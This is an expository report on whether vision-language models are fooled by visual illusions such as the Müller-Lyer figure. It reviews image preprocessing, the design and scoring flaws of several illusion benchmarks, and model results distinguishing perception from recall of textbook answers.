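# Whether current language models still fail tests built from visual illusions

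## What a visual illusion is and how a language model takes in a picture

A visual illusion is a picture or scene that looks different from what measurement shows. Two lines of the same length look unequal, two areas of the same grey look like different greys, or a printed pattern seems to turn. Psychologists have studied such figures since the nineteenth century because people make regular errors with them, and those errors give clues to how vision works. More recently, researchers have shown the same figures to vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. They have also tested VLMs on other perceptual puzzles, such as shapes hidden in fields of dots and drawings of impossible objects. Several of these tests were published with the claim that people pass them and VLMs fail. VLMs have improved a great deal since, so the claim needs checking for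 each test. This requires knowing what people see in the figures and what a model receives when someone uploads one.

### The Müller-Lyer figure

Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, published the best-known illusion in 1889. It can be drawn with two horizontal lines, called shafts, each 300 pixels long, one above the other. Each end of the first shaft has two 60-pixel fins that slant away from it at 45 degrees, so that the end looks like a letter Y lying on its side. The fins on the second shaft fold back over the line to make ordinary arrowheads. Most people see the first shaft, whose fins reach beyond its ends, as clearly longer. The literature uses both "inward" and "outward" for each kind of fin, so it is safest to go by the shape.

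The proportions are not critical. *Susceptibility to geometrical visual illusions in Parkinson's disorder* specifies 40-pixel fins on a 150-pixel line, while Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, used somewhat shorter fins relative to the shaft. The fins are the inducers, the parts of the figure that cause the misperception, and a drawing without them serves as a control image. According to *Expansion of perceived size of visual stimuli*, people overestimate the length of the shaft with fins out and underestimate that of the shaft with arrowheads, compared with a plain line of the same length.

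Experimenters measure the effect by varying the length of one shaft until the two look equal. In a 1992 Japanese study described in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025), the shaft with arrowheads had to be 28% longer than the other, or 84 pixels longer if the other was 300 pixels. The size of the effect depends on the drawing and the task. On his website, the vision scientist Michael Bach offers a single-line version in which the visitor drags an arrow to the midpoint. He puts his own error at about 10% in *Müller-Lyer Illusion*.

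A person who has just measured both lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from this that vision works as a module, cut off from most of what the person knows, since otherwise knowing that the lines are equal ought to make them look equal. The persistence of the illusion also means that a person can honestly answer "the same" to a physical question (which line is longer?) and "the top one" to an appearance question (which line looks longer?). Researchers who test models disagree about which answer to mark as correct.

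### Why the shafts look unequal

Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation. Müller-Lyer's own was that people cannot judge the shaft in isolation, so the fins affect their estimate of its length. The figure with outward fins is wider overall. Later theories of this kind attribute the error to averaging over all the parts of the figure, to the distance between the tips of the fins, or to a mistake about where the shaft ends. A more technical version attributes it to blur, since a similar effect appears in the figure once its fine detail is filtered out. Other theorists have blamed eye movements that overshoot or undershoot the ends of the line.

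Richard Gregory proposed a rival explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion in 1963, and his is the one that reached the textbooks. A shaft with fins pointing away from it resembles the far corner of a room, where walls meet floor and ceiling, while a shaft with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. Gregory argued that the visual system takes the first shaft to be farther away and therefore enlarges it. The theory fitted well with a survey of nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies that Marshall Segall and colleagues were running at the time. American students showed a large effect, and the San of southern Africa hardly any. Segall's group concluded that growing up among carpentered corners strengthens the illusion or even produces it.

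Amir and Firestone argue that the cultural theory is almost certainly false, and their case is strong. The illusion survives when semicircles replace the fins, and even when nine dots replace the whole drawing. Guppies raised in a tank of gravel and plants, and trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food, chose the shaft with fins out. In India, nine children with dense cataracts from birth saw the figure within hours of first seeing clearly, and all nine picked the shaft that other people pick. Defenders of the cultural theory object that nine is a tiny sample, that the measure was crude, and that some of the children may have had some sight earlier. Amir and Firestone reply that the probability of all nine picking that shaft by chance is 1 in 512, and that people blind from birth feel the same illusion when they trace raised lines with a finger. The survey is also flawed, because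 Segall's group discarded more than half of the participants in some samples, and with everyone counted the Zulu would have come out closer to the Western groups.

Different groups of people may see some figures differently. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a preprint on the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that contains both circles and rectangles. Himba villagers in Namibia attended to the circles, while city dwellers in Britain and the United States picked out the rectangles first.

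Earlier studies had reported that people with a larger primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes send) are less susceptible to several illusions, which suggested a common cause in the wiring of that area. Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2026) measured 13 illusions in 30 volunteers, who dragged one part of each figure with a mouse until it matched another, and then scanned the volunteers' brains. They could not reproduce the link with V1, and for the Müller-Lyer figure the data favoured there being no link. Except among variants of the same figure, how strongly a person saw one illusion predicted little about how strongly that person saw another. So there is no general human "susceptibility to illusions" to compare a model with, and a result on one figure is poor evidence about another. *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are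 non-functional*, a 2026 conference poster by Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues, reports that the gap between two arrowheads looks larger or smaller depending on which way they point, but that this has no effect on how fast things seem to move. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which vision stretches the space between the fins for all purposes.

Catherine Howe and Dale Purves looked for places where the Müller-Lyer lines would fit in laser-scanned photographs of hills and vegetation. Where the fins pointed out, the line was more likely to correspond to a physically long object, and adding pictures with buildings did not change this result. A network trained on photographs could, in principle, learn the same pattern. Astrid Zeman and colleagues found in 2013 that a computer model of the human visual pathway also produces the illusion. A VLM that calls the shaft with outward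 fins longer may therefore have copied the answer from a textbook, but not necessarily.

### Six other figures

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 25 classical illusions to test models. Six of them, besides the Müller-Lyer lines, come up repeatedly.

In the Ebbinghaus figure, two discs are the same size, but the one surrounded by small discs looks bigger than the one surrounded by large discs. The Ponzo figure places two equal horizontal bars across a pair of lines that converge upwards like railway tracks, and the upper bar looks longer. In the checker shadow figure, a shadow falls across a chessboard. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are the same grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

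The other three illusions make people see curves, edges or motion that aren't there. In the Hering figure, two straight parallel lines cross a burst of radiating lines and appear to bow outwards. Wundt's version reverses the pattern, and the lines appear to bow inwards. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three black discs, each with a wedge missing, arranged so that the gaps face one another. People see a white triangle with crisp edges where the paper is blank. The rotating snakes are rings of small coloured segments that step from dark to light in a fixed order. The rings seem to turn, in a direction that depends on the order of the steps. Simpler drift patterns also seem to turn, and *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) reports that people reliably see several of them turn clockwise.

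### From pixels to an answer

A VLM receives a picture as a grid of pixels, not as lines or discs. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. The processing that follows varies between models, and the makers of the largest commercial ones publish little about theirs, but it usually has five stages. Each stage can degrade information about a difference in length.

First, software resizes the picture to fit the model's limits. Shrinking it reduces differences in size proportionally and blurs the ends of lines. Some older systems also squash a rectangular picture into a square, which is worse because it changes the relative lengths of lines. If a picture of 1200 by 900 pixels becomes 336 by 336, a horizontal line and a vertical line that were both 300 pixels long reach the model at 84 and 112 pixels.

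Second, the software cuts the picture into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds 588 numbers. The position of the grid doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so one shaft may end in the middle of a patch and the other exactly on a border.

The third stage is the vision encoder, a neural network that turns each patch into a list of numbers. Over many layers, it updates each list using the others, so that the list for a patch also reflects the patch's surroundings. Developers often train encoders to match photographs with their captions. Captions name objects such as dogs and bicycles but rarely mention that one line is a tenth longer than another, so this training does little to make the encoder keep such details.

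The fourth step is the projection, usually a small network that converts the encoder's lists into the format the language model uses for words. Many designs also merge neighbouring patches here, often four into one, to save computation. Merging makes information about location less precise unless the merged list preserves it.

Finally, the language model processes the converted patches together with the question and generates its answer one piece of text at a time. To compare two shafts, it has to find four line ends among hundreds or thousands of patches and relate their positions. But because it was trained on many pages about the Müller-Lyer figure, it can also recognise the drawing and give a recall answer, which is based on what is known about the figure instead of the lengths in this image. A recall answer doesn't use the difference in length, even though that difference reached the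 language model intact.

### What a 10% difference comes to

Suppose a picture 1200 pixels wide contains two plain lines, one 300 pixels long and the other 330, and the patches measure 14 pixels. The resizing mostly determines how much of the difference in length remains after the first two stages.

| Width after resizing | Shorter line | Longer line | Difference in pixels | Difference in patches |
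|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 (unchanged) | 300 pixels, 21.4 patches | 330 pixels, 23.6 patches | 30 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 150 pixels, 10.7 patches | 165 pixels, 11.8 patches | 15 | 1.1 |
| 336 (some older open models) | 84 pixels, 6.0 patches | 92.4 pixels, 6.6 patches | 8.4 | 0.6 |

If the lines share a midpoint, the longer one sticks out by only half of this at each end. At full size that is about one patch, but at a width of 336 it is four pixels, less than a third of a patch. The difference is still detectable, since a line that stops four pixels into a patch gives different numbers from one that stops eight pixels in. But the encoder now has to preserve a detail inside a patch, whereas at full size it only had to register which patches contain any line. One remedy is to enlarge the detail beforehand. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*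 (2026) describes a program that crops a picture to the part with the labelled markers and stretches it to three times its width before the model gets it, which would turn 30 pixels into 90.

Current models seem able to detect small differences in simple pictures. In October 2026, Watanabe tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The pictures measured 1200 by 900 pixels, and some of the control images contained a real difference of 10% in length, size or shade. Haiku without thinking chose the correct side in 77% of its answers, and the other three settings were right at least 99% of the time. All four settings made almost no errors on the plain lines from the Müller-Lyer figure, so these models can distinguish two lines that differ in length by 10%,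 however they respond to the complete figure.

Coarse vision alone would produce errors in both directions. A model that consistently picks the shaft with outward fins has a bias, which the fins could cause. In the drawing described above, the fins make that figure 85 pixels, or six patches, wider than the other, so a model that compared the whole figures instead of just the shafts would consistently err in the same direction as people.

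Researchers had practical reasons to hope such figures would make good tests. They take almost no effort to draw. Watanabe's program produces each of its 25 illusions from a handful of settings and a random seed, and a new seed gives a new picture. Whoever draws the figure knows the true lengths to the pixel. People need no training to judge it, whereas a graduate chemistry test needs chemists to write it and others to check the answers. Jastrzębowska's volunteers did not know the purpose of the experiment and needed only a mouse.

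## What counts as failing an illusion test

People misjudge illusions, so a model can fail a test built from one either by giving the usual human answer or by not giving it. Which one counts as failure depends on what the model is for. A model that assists surveyors should report the true lengths of the Müller-Lyer shafts. But if a person asks a robot for "the darker square" in a scene like the checker shadow figure, where both squares are the same grey, the robot can comply only by choosing the one that looks darker to the person.

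*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was written with requests of this kind in mind and counts the human answer as correct. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) marks answers against the physical truth, on both original figures and edited copies. *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) asks models to explain what is odd about a picture and to find impossible objects. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds photographs of real scenes, such as a man who seems to drink from a giant beer can because the can is close to the camera.

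The scores below are history. The newest model in the table is a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

| Collection | Size | Task | Best model at the time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 100 images, 1,600 items | Compare, pick out, describe or locate objects | Unified-IO XL, 44.5% humanlike at locating | No test beyond the authors |
| Guan and colleagues | 346 images, 1,129 questions, 144 of them on illusions | Yes/no questions | GPT-4V, 67.58% of single questions, 31.42% of question pairs | None on the leaderboard |
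| Shahgir and colleagues | 435 questions on understanding, 1,000 on location | Multiple choice | GPT-4V, 62.99% and 49.7% | 91.03% and 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 1,051 images, 5,548 questions | True/false, multiple choice, description | GPT-4o, 80.59% true/false, 76.75% multiple choice | 92.34% and 89.75% |

### The human answer as the target

Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected pictures in which two objects have identical pixels but look different, so the human answer always differs from the true one. They started with 16 images, covering three kinds of colour illusion and two kinds of size illusion, and made 100 by editing details that don't affect the illusion, such as the colour of the discs in an Ebbinghaus figure. In their main task, the model saw two pictures, the first without the elements that cause the illusion and the second with them, and had to say for each whether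 the objects were the same. The team counted "same" for the first and "different" for the second as humanlike, and "same" for both as free of the illusion. If the model said "different" for the first, it had made an error that the illusion couldn't explain, and the team set the case aside.

Researchers tested 12 versions of four models: OFA, Unified-IO, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. On average, 15.6% of the results were humanlike, 35.4% were free of the illusion, and the rest, about half, were set aside. Tossing a coin would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so it is doubtful that most of these models were judging the objects. The researchers replied that nine of the 12 split unevenly between humanlike and illusion-free answers, and so were not answering at random. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers "same" 70% of the time whatever the picture shows would also split unevenly, 21% to 49%. The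 largest Unified-IO provides stronger evidence, because it produced 142 humanlike results in about 400, or 36%, and guessing "same" at a fixed rate can't produce more than 25% on average.

Others cite this work for its finding that larger models are closer to people. In the main task, the evidence comes mostly from Unified-IO, whose humanlike results rose from 33 in the smallest version to 142 in the largest. The larger LLaVA gave fewer humanlike results than the smaller one (6 against 13), and the second-smallest OFA gave more than the largest (78 against 60). The trend was clearer in the other three tasks, although each correlation there is based on four model sizes.

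Those other tasks had a better safeguard. The model had to pick out, describe or draw a box around an object based on its appearance, such as "the smaller orange ball", first in the original picture and then in a version with the objects flipped, where the answer reverses. It had to get both right to score, so a model that always chooses the left ball scores zero, and one that guesses between two options scores 25%. The best results were 14.0% for picking out and 11.2% for describing, both below guessing, so the models were probably giving the same answer to both pictures. Models did much better at drawing boxes. The team also looked at attention in OFA, which is how heavily the model weights each object when it responds. OFA weighted both objects almost equally without the inducers, but shifted towards the one people pick when they were present, more so in larger versions of the model. This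 is decent evidence that the inducers influenced OFA.

However, all the pairs in the main task are identical, so a model can be scored "free of the illusion" just by giving the same reply to both pictures. The larger LLaVA did so in 195 of its 201 usable cases. It may have resisted the illusion, but its unusable cases make it more likely that the pictures hardly affected its replies. In those cases, about half of the total, it called identical, plain objects different or gave no usable answer.

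### The measured answer as the target

Guan and colleagues addressed this problem by editing the figures so that the true answer changes. Half of their 144 illusion questions are about an original figure, and half are about an edited one. The rest of the collection covers charts, maps, tables, geometry, posters and short sequences of video frames, and has little to do with illusions.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) describes three ways to score HallusionBench. In October 2023, GPT-4V answered 67.58% of individual questions correctly. In the same set of answers, it got every question right for 44.22% of figures and, by the strictest measure, got 31.42% of questions right on every version of the figure. The lowest score went into the HallusionBench paper's abstract and became the one that people repeat.

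Random guessing scored 15.60% on the strictest measure, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower. A model does worse than guessing only if its answers are rigid, because giving the same answer for the original and edited versions of an image fails the pair. LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer "yes", which made up 76% of its wrong answers. GPT-4V could name the famous illusions, but often gave the usual answer for the edited version too. Across all topics, it answered 79.56% of the easy questions correctly, but only 38.37% of those about edited images.

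The team sorted the failures with a decision tree. If a model got the original picture right but gave the same answer for the edited one, they blamed memory and called the failure "language hallucination" (a recall answer, in this report's terms). If it got the original wrong, they blamed its reading of the picture and called the failure "visual illusion", a confusing label because it also covers misread charts. In this collection, 46% of GPT-4V's failures fell under misreading, 22% under memory and 32% under a mixed category.

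Later models score higher. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) reproduces a comparison that Alibaba Cloud published when it announced its Qwen3.5 model in February 2026. Qwen3.5 scored 71.4 on HallusionBench, Kimi K2.5 69.8, Gemini 3 Pro 68.6, GPT-5.2 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 64.1. The table doesn't show which type of accuracy these scores measure. *OpenVLHarness* reports the plain mean of all three types, and if Alibaba did the same, the scores should be compared with GPT-4V's mean of 47.7 rather than its 31.42. That would be a solid improvement, though far from a perfect score.

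*Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026), from November, reports an average of 58.34% for 17 open models across the eight categories of still image, including illusions. The average covers both recent models and the older LLaVA-NeXT family, so the best of the 17 must have scored higher. None of these totals shows how well the models handle illusions, because a model could get all 144 illusion questions wrong and still answer 87% of the collection correctly.

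### Explaining the illusion and finding it

Shahgir and colleagues mostly asked something else, such as "What is unusual about this image?", and offered three to six possible answers. Many of their pictures show impossible objects, hidden shapes or walls painted to look like something they aren't. For the location task, they put two line drawings side by side and asked which, if any, could not exist in three dimensions. GPT-4V got 49.7% right, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all 400 questions right when the pictures were sports cars and the task was to find a given brand, so the format wasn't the obstacle. Three students answered 200 of the impossible-object questions without an error, taking under six seconds per question.

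GPT-4V's other score, 62.99% on understanding, comes from pictures it had already struggled with. The team gathered more than 3,500 images and threw out any illusion that GPT-4V could detect and describe accurately, which left 374. They did this to keep out pictures that the model might have memorised.

The students had instructions to answer how things are, not how they appear, and could zoom in. They still got only 63.04% of the size questions and 60.87% of the colour questions right. These questions use the classical illusions in the collection, and the illusions presumably caused the errors. In an update from July 2024, GPT-4o scored 93.47% on size, 30 points ahead of people. Averaging the categories hides this lead, because GPT-4o was 24 points behind people over the whole collection (67.12% against 91.03%).

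Even GPT-4o's 93.47% may not reflect accurate perception. It got that score after seeing four worked examples, and scored 45.65% without them. The examples came from the four most common categories, including size. A single example in which two different-looking objects turn out to be equal could teach a model to answer "equal" for similar figures, which would nearly always be correct in a category made up largely of equal pairs.

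Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a broader collection. More than half of it, 597 images, consists of real scenes that are hard to interpret because a photograph loses depth. It also includes 164 classic illusions, 26 colour-blindness plates, 19 altered illusions and 245 ordinary pictures with no illusion. Two people answered the questions for a sample of 200 images.

On the true/false questions, GPT-4o scored about 12 points below people overall and about 13 points below them on ordinary pictures, which contain no illusion. Illusions are therefore unlikely to explain that gap. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o did have extra trouble with the classic illusions, trailing people by 21 points on those and by 10 on the ordinary pictures.

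On the altered figures, GPT-4o, the best model in the study, got 50% of the true/false questions right, down from 77% on the classic ones. Four open models got 53% by nearly always answering "True", which doesn't require looking at the picture. Over the whole collection, where 57% of the statements are false, they scored between 43% and 46% the same way. The answer key is debatable here as well. It lists altered illusions as pictures that contain an illusion, so a model would be marked wrong if it detected that the lines really do differ and therefore answered that there was no illusion.

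### Five images and four answerers

For example, a test might consist of five drawings, each showing two horizontal lines and paired with the question "Are the two lines equal in length?"

In the classic image, both shafts are 300 pixels long, and the upper one has the outward fins. The reversed image swaps the fins, so the lower shaft looks longer, but the shafts are still equal. The altered image keeps the classic fins, but its upper shaft really is longer, at 330 pixels. The two control images have no fins. One shows two 300-pixel lines, and the other shows a 330-pixel line and a 300-pixel line.

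Suppose four models take a test based on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal shafts look unequal. The first compares the shafts correctly every time. The second recognises the figure and replies "equal" because that is the famous answer, and it compares lengths only when the lines have no arrowheads. The third misjudges the lengths as people do. The fourth answers "equal" to every question.

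| Answerer | Classic | Reversed | Altered | Equal control | Unequal control | Right by measurement | Matches the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurer | equal | equal | unequal | equal | unequal | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Reciter | equal | equal | equal | equal | unequal | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fooled | unequal | unequal | unequal | equal | unequal | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Constant | equal | equal | equal | equal | equal | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

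On the classic image alone, the measurer, the reciter and the constant answerer all say "equal", and only the fooled answerer gets it wrong. A test made only of classic figures would therefore give full marks to someone who never looks. Adding the equal control, as Zhang and colleagues (2023) did in their main task, doesn't separate these three, because they all say "equal" again. Pairing the classic image with the altered one, as Guan and colleagues did, identifies the measurer, who gets both right, but the other three each score one out of two. To separate all four, a test needs the classic image, the altered image and the unequal control.

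The reversed image helps when the question is which line is longer, but it adds nothing to this question. A model that answers "the top one" for the classic figure may be fooled by the illusion, or it may tend to answer "top" regardless of the image, and swapping the fins shows which.

Experiments with altered figures also have to account for which shaft is lengthened. The fooled answerer gets the altered image right by luck, because the shaft that looks longer really is longer. If the shaft with arrowheads were longer by just enough to cancel the illusion, both the fooled answerer and the reciter would wrongly say "equal".

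The five answers in the constant answerer's row could also come from a model that looks carefully but cannot detect a difference of 30 pixels. Watanabe's results with plain lines make this unlikely for the models he tested, but ruling it out for a weaker model would require repeating the unequal control with a larger difference.

Scoring against the human answer moves the fooled answerer from joint last to first and drops the measurer to 3 of 5. Either column is legitimate if the scoring matches the question. "Are the lines equal?" is a physical question, so marking a model down for answering it correctly is unfair. A researcher who wants to know whether a model shares the illusion should ask about appearance, although a model that has learned about the illusion from text can answer that from memory too.

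The fooled and the constant answerer both score 60% by measurement, and they have almost nothing in common. One way to bring this out is to check whether an answerer goes wrong on the same images as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used a standard measure for this, called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

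Agreement here means that the model and the person are both right or both wrong about an image. Expected agreement is what two unrelated answerers with the same accuracies would reach by chance. In this example, the person is the fooled answerer. When both accuracies are 60%, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The constant answerer agrees with the person only on the equal control, which is one image in five, so κ = (0.20 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about −0.67. A second fooled answerer gets a κ of 1. The measurer gets exactly 0 because it makes no errors, so its agreement with the person equals the expected agreement.

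The same split appears in real models. Athreya and Malladi gave 45 of them a set of filled silhouettes that ten people had already tried to recognise. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, made errors that matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. This shows that a model can be more accurate than people on a visual task without seeing it as they do. Silhouettes are not illusions, though, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to illusion tests.

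A single accuracy figure on an illusion test is informative only if it is perfect and the test includes every kind of image. A perfect score then rules out a model that recites the known answer to the classic illusion, one that is fooled by the illusion, and one that always gives the same answer. Below that, the score depends as much on the mix of images as on the model. With eight classic figures and two altered ones, the reciting model scores 80% and the fooled model 20%. With two classic figures and eight altered ones, those scores are reversed.

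## When a famous illusion is altered

GPT-4V often gave the textbook answer to the edited illusions in HallusionBench, but those wrong answers could also mean that it had not noticed the edits. Later experiments added control images and varied the size of the changes. Their results are good evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 answered from memory on some figures, but the evidence that memory explains most of the failures is weaker than it looks.

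### Ducks that are only ducks

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten well-known figures and removed the illusion from each. He replaced the duck-rabbit, an 1892 drawing that people can see as either animal, with an ordinary duck. He gave the Müller-Lyer shafts very different lengths, and he drew real grey blobs at the crossings of a white grid where people normally see faint illusory ones. He also made a simplified control for every figure except an elephant with an unclear number of legs.

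Eight models answered a question about each picture, such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" Ullman gave a point for the answer a person would give. A model could earn the point on an original figure by either reporting the illusory appearance or explaining the illusion, but it had to describe what was there on the altered figures and the controls.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the original illusions but also called most of the altered figures illusions. The other five models (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) had mixed results, closer to those of a model that gives the same answer for every image. Such a model would average about 50%, because an answer such as "the blue line" is either right for all three versions of a figure or wrong for all three.

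The three leading models also reported illusions in some of the controls, which Ullman had not expected. A control contains little of the famous figure, so the wording of the question may have contributed. "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is close to the wording used on web pages about the checker shadow. When Ullman began each question with "In the following visual illusion", the same three models called all or nearly all of the altered figures illusions. This is weaker evidence of memory, because the phrase was false and the models may simply have accepted it.

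The changes were huge, so coarse vision can't explain these errors. But the study is small, with only one altered version per illusion, and Ullman assumed that people would get everything right instead of testing them. He concedes that someone who knows the checker-shadow illusion might glance at the altered version and give the usual answer, though a closer look would correct it.

### Did GPT-4o know the pictures?

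In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that GPT-4o had been trained on its test images. They had it explain each picture in IllusionVQA, the collection by Shahgir and colleagues, and 59.3% of the explanations contained a phrase like "well-known" or "famous". For simple illusions made of coloured rectangles, 84.2% of the explanations used words like "typical" or "classic". The team concluded that GPT-4o had probably been trained on these images. That goes a little too far, since a psychology student would also call a newly drawn Ebbinghaus figure a classic. But a model that recognises the type of figure can answer from memory, even if it wasn't trained on that exact image.

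The team also compared a checker shadow picture from the web with a new scene in which a skier has two ground shadows of the same grey. GPT-4o named the checker shadow illusion and correctly said that the squares had the same pixel values, but it described one of the skier's shadows as slightly darker. The two questions were worded differently, which may have affected the answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaVA were also bad at comparing colours in general. Without extra training on the task, they scored only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing, even on pictures without an illusion. This weakness is enough to explain the mistake about the skier. It also makes GPT-4o unlikely to have worked out the correct answer about the checker shadow from the pixels.

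Memory was only one influence on the answers. Mao's team also tested image models with no language component, and their output also matched the pixel values less well when a picture contained an illusion.

### How VI-Probe works

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, the most thorough test of the recall explanation. The test is built from 27 illusions. Eleven concern size or length, seven brightness or colour, and nine orientation, for example whether lines are straight or parallel. Some are variants of one another, such as the Hering figure drawn horizontally and vertically.

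The released dataset, *VI Probe*, contains 290 original figures and 2,900 altered ones, ten for each original. Each of the 3,190 pictures has a control without the inducers and a copy with visual hints, such as an overlaid measuring grid. An altered figure's control keeps the real difference, so it is an unequal control in the terms used earlier for the five Müller-Lyer drawings, while the originals have equal controls.

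Models answered two opposite questions about every picture: whether the lines were equal in length, and whether they were different. From the answers, Sun's team computed two scores:

polarity-flip consistency = pictures with opposite answers to the two questions / all pictures

polarity-flip accuracy = pictures with both answers correct / all pictures

Random guessing would score 50% for consistency (opposite answers to the two questions about a picture) and 25% for accuracy (both answers correct). Always answering "yes" would score zero on both. GPT-5 gave opposite answers for 92.32% of pictures, but both were correct for only 61.24%, so both were wrong for nearly a third. The paper's main results table, however, lists its consistency as 82.51%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

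The paired questions can reveal a preference for the word "yes", but not for the judgement "equal". A program that called every pair equal, however the question was phrased, would be perfectly consistent, scoring 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered figures. In 25 of the 27 illusions, the correct answer for the original is "equal" or a similar judgement ("the same", "straight", "parallel" or "aligned").

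To separate the effect of the famous figure from the difficulty of the comparison, Sun's team used the controls. Their illusion multiplier, R, divides the change in accuracy on the illusions by the change on the controls:

R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered figures| / (|accuracy on equal controls − accuracy on unequal controls| + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% on the originals to 4.45% on the altered figures, a drop of 87.27 points. Its accuracy on the controls fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31 points. Dividing the first drop by the second gives about 1.97.

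The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, all released in 2025. These are the results for eight of them, with both answers required to be correct:

| Model | Originals | Altered figures | Equal controls | Unequal controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |
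| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69% | 23.14% | 88.97% | 30.34% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1, as with GPT-5, as memory overriding perception, and an R around 1, as with Claude Opus 4.1, as the two competing. They attribute the Qwen models' lower values to weak vision, and they single out Claude Haiku 4.5 as a model that relies on the image it is shown.

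### Problems with the multiplier

The labels are more precise than the numbers justify. They assign different problems to Qwen3-VL-32B (0.96) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1.01). The paper also describes Qwen2.5-VL-3B as losing nearly the same amount on illusions and controls, but the model lost 8 points on the illusions and 64 on the controls.

R also doesn't show whether a model did better on the originals or the altered figures, because the formula takes absolute values. In a supplementary test on the size illusions, GPT-4o scored 70.25% on the originals and 20.50% on the altered figures, which gave an R of 1.04. GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on the originals and 66.94% on the altered figures, which gave an R of 1.15. By the usual interpretation of R, GPT-4o-mini would be slightly more dependent on memory than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o-mini rarely gave the textbook answer.

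Averaging a model's accuracy on the originals and the altered figures is more informative. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average about 48.1%, GPT-5 by nearly always answering "equal" and Haiku by splitting its answers. The program that calls every pair equal would average 50%, and none of the 15 models reached that. Some of the shortfall comes from contradictory pairs of answers, which score nothing. Haiku contradicted itself on roughly three pictures in ten, so it may have distinguished the two kinds of figure better than its average suggests.

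Haiku's results are also consistent with the inducers misleading it. It answered 84% of the equal controls correctly but only 46% of the originals, so adding the inducers made it more likely to call equal things different, as it does with people. On the Ebbinghaus figure, Haiku scored 96% on the altered versions and 0% on the originals. Sun's team cite the 96%, the highest score of any model, as a sign that Haiku relies less on memory, but a model that always answered "different" would get much the same scores.

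The team also concludes that more capable models depend more on memory, citing GPT-5-Nano's R of 0.12 as part of the evidence. But Nano judged only 56% of the equal controls correctly, and these are about the easiest visual comparisons possible, so its low R mostly reflects how often it fails to recognise equality. Among the Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version has a higher R than the 235-billion-parameter version.

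### The Müller-Lyer results

The best evidence for recall comes from the Müller-Lyer figure, but it is hidden in the averages over 27 illusions. Sun's team also tested a version with only the fins and asked the usual question about "the two black lines". The table shows how often models gave the textbook answer for that version.

| Model | Original | Altered | Equal control | Unequal control | Fins only |
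|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 61% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 32% | 73% |

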